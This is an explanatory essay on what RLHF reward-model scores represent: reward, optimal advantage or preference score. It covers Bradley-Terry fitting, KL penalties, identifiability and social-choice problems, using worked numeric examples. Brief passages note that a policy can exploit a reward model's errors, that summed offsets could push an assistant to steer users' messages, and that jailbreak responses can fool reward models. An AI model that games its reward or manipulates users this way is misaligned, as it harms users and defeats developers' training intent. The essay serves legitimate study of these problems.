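# What a reward model trained on human comparisons represents: reward, advantage or preference score

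## From human comparisons to a fine-tuned language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. Raters compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and further training changes the system so that it produces outputs the network predicts raters will prefer. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, and ChatGPT later made it famous. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF is now one of several training stages. It follows a stage in which the model imitates example answers, and it is now used alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

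The network that predicts the raters' choices is called a reward model, and it gives each response to a prompt a single number. "Reward" has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, and it is not obvious that the number fits that meaning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that it is often something else. "Score" is a neutral term for the number.

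### Collecting choices and fitting the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to produce the InstructGPT models, the immediate forerunners of ChatGPT. The company first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked the model's responses to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without human labels.

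*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct as of its last update and a suggestion to check a current source. The rater preferred the second response. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, with no grade for either response and no reason for the choice.

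Reading a prompt takes time, so it is more efficient to collect several comparisons for each one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had people pick the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The choices are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose data they had not seen about 70% of the time.

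The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to a choice, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired contests. Each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is the exponential of the score r, the share becomes a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

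P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The strengths are then about 7.39 and 2.72, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In the example, the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. Had the rater chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and gradient descent would have pushed the two scores towards each other much harder than it now pushes them apart. Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same losses, since only the difference enters the formula. Ouyang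 and colleagues used that freedom to shift all scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

### Raising the score under a KL penalty

The last step changes the language model, which in this setting is the policy: the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The aim is a policy whose responses have a high expected score. A reward model is only an approximation, though, and a policy that chases its output without restraint will find responses that score well because of the network's errors. The standard remedy is a cost for straying from a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this step. The quantity to maximise is

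expected score − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

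This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out. For each prompt,

optimal probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(score of y / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's habits and tilts them towards high scores, exponentially so.

In a simplified version of the South African example, the two answers are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, so Z is about 5.05 and the optimal probability of the Ramaphosa answer is 0.73. After the penalty, the optimal policy has a higher total than the obvious alternatives. The reference policy has an expected score of 1.5 and no penalty, for a total of 1.5. A policy that always gives the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2 and a penalty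 of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, for a total of 1.31. The optimal policy has an expected score of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62.

The optimal probability equals the Bradley-Terry probability here only because the reference probabilities are equal and β = 1. Halving β raises the optimal probability to 0.88. If β is 1 but the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of only 0.2, the optimal probability is 0.40, which is double the reference probability but still leaves the higher-scoring answer less likely than the other.

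Developers often choose much smaller penalties. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used a β of 0.05, and 0.0325 with its largest reward models, on the reasoning that better reward models are harder to exploit. If two responses had equal reference probabilities and scores one point apart, a β of 0.05 would put the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one at e²⁰, nearly 500 million to one. A penalty's strength depends on how widely the scores are spread, and in practice training only approximates the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged the formula to express the score in terms of the policy, which makes it possible to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

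### What an action is worth

Explaining what a reward is requires reinforcement learning theory, which we have not needed so far in describing the score. A short invented conversation is enough to show the theory's main terms.

A user writes that their laptop won't start. The assistant can guess the cause and tell them to replace the battery, or it can ask what the screen shows. A guess is sometimes right, so it earns an immediate reward of 2, and the best second reply after it earns 1 more. The question earns no reward itself, but the user's answer narrows down the fault, so the best second reply then earns 5. The conversation ends after the second reply.

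The *state* is the situation in which the assistant must act, here the conversation so far, beginning with the user's complaint. The *action* is what it chooses to do, for instance asking about the screen. The *reward* is the number that comes with that one action, which is 0 for asking and 2 for guessing. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point onwards. Asking and then giving the best second reply has a return of 0 + 5 = 5, while guessing and then continuing as well as possible has a return of 2 + 1 = 3.

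A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At 0.9, the two returns become 4.5 and 2.9. At 0.5 they are equal, and below that guessing has the higher return. At 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The remaining terms describe what a state or action is worth to an agent that plays perfectly from then on. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected return available from it. For the opening state, this is 5 without discounting. The *optimal action value*, written Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action first and choosing optimally afterwards. The *optimal advantage* is Q minus the optimal value of the state. Knox and colleagues describe it as measuring how much an action reduces the expected return relative to optimal behaviour. It is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one.

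| | Ask about the screen | Guess the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal action value, discount factor 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Optimal advantage, discount factor 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Optimal action value, discount factor 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal advantage, discount factor 0 | −2 | 0 |

Reward and optimal advantage rank the two replies in opposite orders when future rewards count. Without future rewards, they differ only by a constant, so they give the same ranking and the same gap of 2 between the replies.

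### Whole replies and single tokens

In the laptop conversation, an action was a whole reply, and the user's next message became part of the next state. This is the turn level. But a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At the token level, each token is an action, so the reply "What does the screen show?" is a series of about half a dozen actions. The first action is "What", the next state is the user's complaint followed by "What", the second action is "does", and so on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses this token-level setup, with one response as the whole episode.

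The token and turn levels differ in size and in whether the user takes part, since the user replies only between turns, not between tokens such as "What" and "does". Knox and colleagues call the token-by-token version an artificial restriction, used as a way to search an enormous space of possible replies, and say the real interaction happens at the turn level.

Standard training leaves out what happens after the model's first response. Ouyang and colleagues gave the model a prompt, let it produce one response, computed the score, and ended the episode. A problem with one action and no later steps is called a bandit problem. An assistant trained this way on the laptop complaint would never see the user's answer about the screen. If it were trained on the immediate reward in the table, it would learn to guess.

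Lambert writes that the discount factor is 1 in virtually all RLHF implementations, while Knox and colleagues write that these systems in effect set it to 0. Both are correct, because they describe different timescales. The factor is 1 across the tokens of one reply, since the score applies to the reply as a whole. It is in effect 0 across the turns of a conversation, since training ignores everything after the current reply. Lambert adds that discounting may become relevant again for models that take a series of actions, such as running code or browsing the web.

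### How a policy-gradient method uses the score

The closed form above gives the best policy, but nobody can compute Z for a real language model because the sum runs over every possible response. Training instead moves toward that policy in small steps. A policy-gradient method samples a response, gets its score, and changes the model's parameters to make the response more probable, in proportion to the score. This rule alone would make every response with a positive score more probable, including poor ones, so implementations first subtract a baseline, a number representing the score expected for that prompt.

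The South African answers show the effect. In a simplified case with no KL penalty, the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log odds of giving the Ramaphosa answer. It starts at zero, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. Without a baseline, sampling the Ramaphosa answer moves the parameter by 2 × 0.5 = +1 and sampling the Zuma answer moves it by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, each times a small step size. The average is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but half the individual updates go the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 1.5 changes the rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, so either sample moves the parameter by +0.25. The average is unchanged, and the updates no longer vary. Any baseline that does not depend on which response was sampled leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the effects of subtracting the same amount from every reward therefore cancel out.

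Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which refines this scheme in two ways. It trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the remaining return from each partial response, and uses the prediction as a separate baseline for each token. It also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, say from 0.10 to beyond 0.12, there is no incentive to move it further. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is normally given only at the last token, while the KL penalty is applied at every token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a more recent method, has no value function and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

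Practitioners call the result of the subtraction an "advantage", which is easy to confuse with the optimal advantage. It compares an action with the current policy's average, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose the laptop assistant asks and guesses equally often at first, then always gives the best second reply. Under this policy, the opening state has a value of 4, and the advantages of asking and guessing are +1 and −1. The optimal advantages are still 0 and −2. PPO computes advantages relative to the current policy from whatever signal it receives, so its use of them doesn't tell us whether the reward model's score was already an optimal advantage.

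### Three readings of the score

If the score is a reward, it measures how good a reply is on its own, and it makes sense to add it to the rewards of later replies. If it is an optimal advantage, it measures how far the reply falls short of the best one available, with future effects already included, so the right way to use it is to pick the highest-scoring reply at each turn. If it is a preference score, it summarizes choices between responses to the same prompt, and its absolute level has no meaning. Liu and colleagues come close to this third view when they advise either fixing the level by convention or interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

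Knox and colleagues asked whether the fitted score represents reward or optimal advantage. They wrote the preference formula with an unspecified function in place of the score, and observed that the usual loss fits this function in the same way whichever quantity the raters judge by. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters in the laptop example would prefer the guess about 88% of the time if they judged by immediate reward, and the question about 88% of the time if they judged by optimal advantage. The same code would fit a score to either set of choices and label it a reward.

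## What comparisons determine about the score, and what they leave open

More comparisons make a reward model's predictions more accurate, but some features of the score remain undetermined however many comparisons raters supply. Statisticians call these features unidentifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined what remains ambiguous about a reward function for several kinds of data, including comparisons between stretches of behaviour. They also examined which uses of the reward this affects, since an ambiguity is harmless when it doesn't change the result.

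### A free constant for every prompt

Take a prompt x and add the same constant c(x), a prompt offset, to the scores of all its responses. For any two responses A and B,

[r(A) + c(x)] − [r(B) + c(x)] = r(A) − r(B)

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so every predicted comparison between responses to x stays the same, and so does the loss.

Here are two sets of invented scores for the South African question and the laptop complaint. In the second set, the scores for both answers to the South African question are 5 lower, and the other scores are unchanged.

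| Prompt | Response | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African president | Ramaphosa | 7 | 2 |
| South African president | Zuma | 6 | 1 |
| Laptop won't start | Ask about the screen | 3 | 3 |
| Laptop won't start | Guess the battery | 1 | 1 |

In the first set, the Ramaphosa answer scores 7 and the question about the screen scores 3. In the second set, the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the question still scores 3. Both sets predict that raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer 73% of the time, and asking about the screen to guessing 88% of the time. No comparison between answers to the same prompt could favour one set over the other, so the scores of 7 and 3 are no reason to think that the Ramaphosa answer is better than the question about the screen.

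A trained network still outputs definite numbers. Their level can come from the network's starting weights, from similarities between prompts, or from a small penalty on large scores, which developers often add to keep the fit stable. If every response had its own freely adjustable score, a penalty on squared scores would make the scores for each prompt average zero. A typical answer to an easy question would then score the same as a typical answer to a hopeless one, even though no rater had judged them equal.

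Comparisons leave less of the score undetermined when the segments (stretches of behaviour) start in different states, as they did when people compared the behaviour of simulated robots. Those comparisons also fix the scores in different states relative to each other. With enough of them, and segments of equal length, only one constant, shared by all states, is left undetermined. Language-model datasets usually pair responses to the same prompt, which leaves one undetermined constant per prompt.

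An optimal action value and an optimal advantage also differ only by the offset. In the laptop example without discounting, the offset is 5, the value of the opening state. Raters would make the same choices with the same frequencies whether they judged single replies by optimal action value or by optimal advantage.

### Why single-reply training ignores the offset

The KL-penalised optimum weights each response by its reference probability times exp(score / β), then divides by Z, the sum of these weights. Adding an offset c(x) to the scores multiplies each weight and Z by exp(c(x) / β), so the factor cancels. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers have weights of about 548 and 202 under the first set of scores and 3.69 and 1.36 under the second. The optimal probability of the Ramaphosa answer is 0.73 in both cases.

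The objective gives the same result, because offsets add to it the average of c(x) over the training prompts. The policy cannot change that average as long as the prompts come from a fixed set. By the same reasoning, a developer can safely compare two policies by their average scores on the same prompts, but not on different ones.

The condition that prompts are fixed fails in a conversation, because the assistant's first reply influences what the user writes next, and therefore the prompt for its second reply. If training adds up scores over turns, the offsets reward the assistant for steering the user towards some messages and away from others, which can do harm.

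### Strength of preference, divided by noise

Differences between scores survive the offset, and it is tempting to read them as amounts of quality. They measure quality only relative to the raters' noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions under which choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed utility. A rater perceives that utility plus an error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then

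P(A preferred to B) = logistic((utility of A − utility of B) / b)

where b is the spread of the errors. The choices reveal the ratio and never b on its own, so the fitted score is utility divided by b.

Suppose a coding prompt and a poetry prompt each have two responses, one better than the other by 1 unit of utility. Raters judge code carefully, with b = 0.5, and poems erratically, with b = 2. The score gaps are then 2 for code and 0.5 for poetry, and the better response wins 88% of the code comparisons and 62% of the poetry comparisons. Someone reading only the scores would conclude that the gap in utility is four times as large for code as for poetry.

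Sun and colleagues also calculated how often raters would label a pair correctly if the utilities of responses to a prompt were normally distributed. The rate depends on the raters' sharpness multiplied by the standard deviation of the utilities. It is about 67% when this product is 1 and 78% when it is 2. Doubling the raters' sharpness has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation, so a developer cannot tell from the labels whether the raters are sharper or the responses vary more in utility.

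Unlike the offset, the scale affects training. Doubling all scores has exactly the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β. Adjusting β can't correct for noise that varies between prompts, because a single β applies to all of them. The policy then changes most on prompts where raters find the choice easy, which aren't necessarily the prompts where the choice matters most.

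The assumed shape of the noise matters too. The general assumption, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it, is

P(A preferred to B) = F(r(A) − r(B))

where the link function F rises from 0 to 1 and treats the two responses symmetrically. Gumbel errors make F the logistic function. Normally distributed errors make it the cumulative normal curve, which gives an older model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose raters prefer one response 60% of the time and another, in a different pair, 99% of the time. Under the logistic link the gaps are 0.41 and 4.60, so the second preference is about 11 times as strong as the first. Under the normal link the gaps are 0.25 and 2.33, a ratio of about 9.

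In principle, data can show which link is right. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic link implies that A beats C 90.0% of the time, and the normal link implies 91.1%. Detecting that difference would take thousands of judgements of the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain one judgement per pair.

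Sun and colleagues argue that much of this is unimportant, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Order is enough when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but the KL-penalised optimum also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which enter through an exponential. Stretching the gap between the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers from 1 to 3 preserves their order but raises the optimal probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 0.73 to 0.95. Researchers have used this effect by deliberately reshaping scores before reinforcement learning.

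| Change to the scores | Predicted comparisons | Highest-scoring response | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant at one prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every score | More lopsided | Same | As if β were halved |
| Stretch some gaps but keep the order | Different | Same | Different |

### The discount factor drops out

Early work on learning from comparisons assumed that raters judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. With a discount factor γ, the partial return is

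r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with one term for each action. A segment with one action has only the first term, r₀, and γ has vanished. The likelihood of the raters' choices is then the same for every discount factor, and so is the fitted score. (At γ = 0 this relies on the usual convention that 0⁰ = 1.) In language-model training, where the single action is a whole response, this is the normal case.

Knox and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the partial-return reading, because the discount factor often determines which policy is best. In the laptop conversation, asking is better than guessing only when γ is above 0.5. Raters who compared only first replies, and judged them by immediate reward, would not help a developer choose γ. If they compared complete two-reply conversations instead, a preference for the one that begins with the question would show that γ is above 0.5.

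If raters judge by optimal advantage instead, their foresight does affect their choices. Those who give the future full weight favour asking by 2 units, and those who ignore it favour guessing by 2. But the choices don't distinguish foresight from taste. A rater with γ = 0.5 is indifferent between the replies, and so is a rater who gives the future full weight and finds them equally good.

### Many raters, one score

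The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single utility and treats variation in choices as noise. But most datasets pool choices from many people, who can disagree even when each of them is certain.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer response B by 3 units, and each rater always picks the response they prefer. The average advantage of A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B has the higher average utility. But A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them scores A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the minority preferred B by 300 units instead of 3.

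Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.05, a value developers have used, the optimal policy favours A by 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1.

Some noise in the raters' judgement would not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled choice frequencies cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average utility unless the link function is linear, and the logistic function is not. For example, if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and 60% prefer A by 1.5 units of utility while 40% prefer B by 3.72, the population picks A half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Yet B's average utility is 0.59 units higher.

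*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

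They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which implies that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

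Borda count can fail to choose the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count. For example, suppose we add a third response, C, which makes the same point as B in slightly worse words, and 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. The fitted scores below assume that each pair was compared equally often, with A's score set to zero.

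| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A wins both of its contests, but B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that raters choose A over B 42% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time.

This outcome is defensible because every rater puts B first or second, while 40% put A last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that rewards broad acceptability over a narrower majority. The effect of removing C from the dataset is harder to defend. With only the comparison between A and B left, A leads by 0.41, so whether A or B scores higher depends on whether someone happened to sample a clumsy paraphrase of B. Language models produce near-duplicates all the time. Halpern and colleagues describe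 a proposed correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but the developer then has to decide which responses count as close.

If the score is a tally of votes, raters can also vote tactically. Suppose the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B. The averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A now has the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

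These results assume an ideal fit, with unlimited data and a score for each response that can vary independently. A real network shares its parameters across responses. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them, because the fit gives priority to other comparisons. Data preparation also changes the voting rule. Many developers replace a split vote with a single majority label before fitting. The scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests each wins (the Copeland rule), which puts A first in the example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model draws on a vast space of possible responses and changes as the data come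 in.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged whether responses avoided harm. Their method detected the disagreement between the two groups without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also greatly reduced how often the reward model gave the higher score to a response produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

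### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooled preferences may not form a ranking, even when each rater's preferences do. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three responses have the same Borda count, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair, although every actual split is two to one. No set of scores could match all three majorities, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

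Two proposals from 2023 drop the score and work with the preference probabilities themselves. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, set them side by side. The first, by Azar and colleagues, is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It looks for a policy whose responses raters often prefer to those of a fixed opponent policy, subject to the usual KL penalty. The optimum has a familiar form:

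optimal probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(average win rate of y against the opponent / τ)

where τ plays the part of β. The average win rate is a Borda count, with the opponent's responses as the other candidates. IPO therefore does not escape Borda count's verdicts. In the three-response example it would still favour B over A, relative to the reference policy, if the opponent chose evenly among the responses.

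IPO changes the spacing between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores grows without limit as the preference approaches unanimity, and no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite gap. IPO instead uses win rates, which cannot exceed 1. Azar and colleagues worried that the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, can drift towards policies that always give the same response, and bounded win rates guard against that.

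The second proposal, by Munos and colleagues, replaces the fixed opponent with one that adapts. Two policies compete to produce the response that raters prefer, and each incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can do better by changing alone. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time when preferences are circular, and always gives A in the example with the paraphrase, because A beats everything else.

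Calandriello and colleagues proved that IPO's solution is the Nash equilibrium of this game if both responses in each comparison are drawn from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. The main theoretical difference between the two methods is therefore the choice of opponent.

Neither proposal recovers how strongly raters prefer one response to another. If 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 3 units, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives A.

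### What rankings cannot support

Several recent papers examine how much a developer loses by collecting only rankings. Economists call information about order *ordinal* and information about amounts *cardinal*. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) considers a learner that can request unlimited, error-free comparisons. Any remaining failure is then due to the type of data, since more labels or better raters would not help.

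Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can select the best available model in every case. The difficulty comes from trade-offs between prompts, and it arises even when all the preferences are a single developer's. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Another model has better style on two other prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2 units. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, so if training can't produce a model with all three improvements, the comparisons favor the worse model.

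Choice frequencies would not measure how much better one response is than another, even if a dataset contained enough repeated judgements to estimate those frequencies. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns about the same score gap to both improvements.

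Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which reportedly took them 6–10% longer than simple choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted those for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices under the Bradley-Terry assumption. This is good evidence that raters can express strength of preference consistently, and that Bradley-Terry fitting does not recover it. The evidence that the amounts are the right measure of importance is weaker, because the test measured agreement with stated payments, which only one of the two models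 had seen in training, and no money changed hands.

Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution, and count this against Bradley-Terry. But the Bradley-Terry assumption is about the noise in judging one pair, and the spread of amounts across thousands of pairs also depends on how much the pairs differ.

Payments give information about the scale of the scores but not their offset. Each amount is for a change from one response to another on the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores still leaves the amounts unchanged. Knowing these differences in value is enough to choose a policy on fixed prompts. The developer needs to know that the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as one stylistic improvement, but not how good the original medical answer was.

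Halpern and colleagues bound how much average utility can be lost when many raters are involved. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by a sharpness η. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the choices. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2, and the Nash approach attains that bound. Bradley-Terry fitting without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η, and the known upper bound on its distortion grows with η².

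Less noisy raters make the worst case worse because noise carries information. A rater who wavers between two responses reveals that the responses are close in value, while one who always picks the better response reveals only which it is. These are worst-case bounds, so they do not predict the loss on a typical dataset. Halpern and colleagues also describe ways to reduce the loss, such as asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of rater the population contains.

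### Comparing answers to different questions

Mathematically, the two responses in a comparison don't have to share a prompt. If a rater compares an answer to the South African question with a reply to the laptop complaint, the predicted probability depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so the comparison constrains that difference. One well-estimated comparison of this kind determines one prompt's offset relative to the other's. If a chain of them links every prompt in a dataset, only a single constant common to all the scores remains undetermined.

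Sun and colleagues recommend such cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they should produce more accurate labels. Some prompts get better responses than others, so two responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in utility than two responses to the same prompt, and wider gaps are easier to judge. They prove that average accuracy is at least as high across prompts as within them if the utilities at each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same general shape. By their figures for normal distributions, if typical quality varied between prompts as much as responses vary within a prompt, accuracy would rise from about 67% to 73%.

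The theorem also assumes that raters are equally good at both kinds of comparison, which is doubtful. Most people can say which of two answers about South Africa is better, but it is much less clear what it means for one of them to be better than a question about a laptop screen. Raters might consider how well each reply handles its own prompt, how much each user stands to gain, or which topic they find more interesting. Their comparisons would fix the offsets whichever criterion they used, but at different levels.

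Cross-prompt comparisons could therefore test the readings as well as serve as a remedy. Two replies that are each the best available for their prompts both have an optimal advantage of zero, so raters who judge by advantage should be indifferent between them, while raters who judge by the total return that follows a reply should prefer the one in the more promising situation. The test would require raters who understand the question and apply one standard throughout. It would not determine the score's scale, and pooling the raters' answers would still amount to counting votes.

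### What the rater has in mind

Ordinary same-prompt comparisons can't be used to test whether a score is a reward or an optimal advantage. Subtracting each prompt's highest score from all the scores for that prompt leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. The highest score for every prompt is then zero. Knox and colleagues proved that when the highest reward in every state is zero, an agent does best by always choosing a highest-reward action. Every state's optimal value is then zero, so each action's optimal advantage equals its reward. Any fitted score can therefore serve as a reward or, after this shift, as an optimal advantage, with no change in how well it fits the data.

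When raters use different standards, the fitted score can reflect a standard that none of them uses. Suppose 60% of raters judge the laptop replies by immediate reward and prefer the guess, while 40% think ahead and prefer the question, and none of them makes mistakes. The fitted score favours guessing by 0.41. A single rater who judged by optimal advantage with a discount factor of about 0.4 would produce the same gap, but every actual rater either ignores the second reply or gives it full weight.

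The proofs take the raters' standard as given and show what can be inferred about it from their choices. Identifying that standard requires other evidence, such as what raters know about the consequences of a reply, what they are told to consider, and whether their choices change when an experimenter changes what happens later but keeps the immediate reward the same.

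## Competing accounts of what a rater judges

A preference model is a hypothesis about how a rater chooses between segments. In the most common models, the rater gives each segment a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that the rater prefers one segment to the other. The models differ in what that number represents, and this section considers four possibilities.

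| Preference model | Number the rater gives a segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | r₀ + r₁ + … (rewards inside the segment) |
| Bootstrapped return | partial return + V(end) |
| Change in expected return | partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start) |
| Negated regret | sum over steps of Q\*(state, action) − V\*(state) |

V\* and Q\* are the undiscounted optimal state and action values. V, with no star, is the future reward the rater expects from a state, rightly or wrongly.

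Partial return has been the standard assumption since the early work on simulated robots. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a replacement. Regret is a sum of optimal advantages, so it measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones.

In their simplest example, an agent walks across a grid to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one segment it takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. If both segments start six steps from the goal, the starting state has an optimal value of −6. The first segment ends eight steps away, in a state with a value of −8, and the second ends four steps away, in a state with a value of −4.

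| | Two steps away | Two steps towards |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | −2 − 8 = −10 | −2 − 4 = −6 |
| Change in expected return | −10 + 6 = −4 | −6 + 6 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return is indifferent, while one who judges by any of the other three numbers picks the second segment about 98% of the time. The starting distance doesn't affect the regrets, because each step away wastes both that step and the one needed to undo it.

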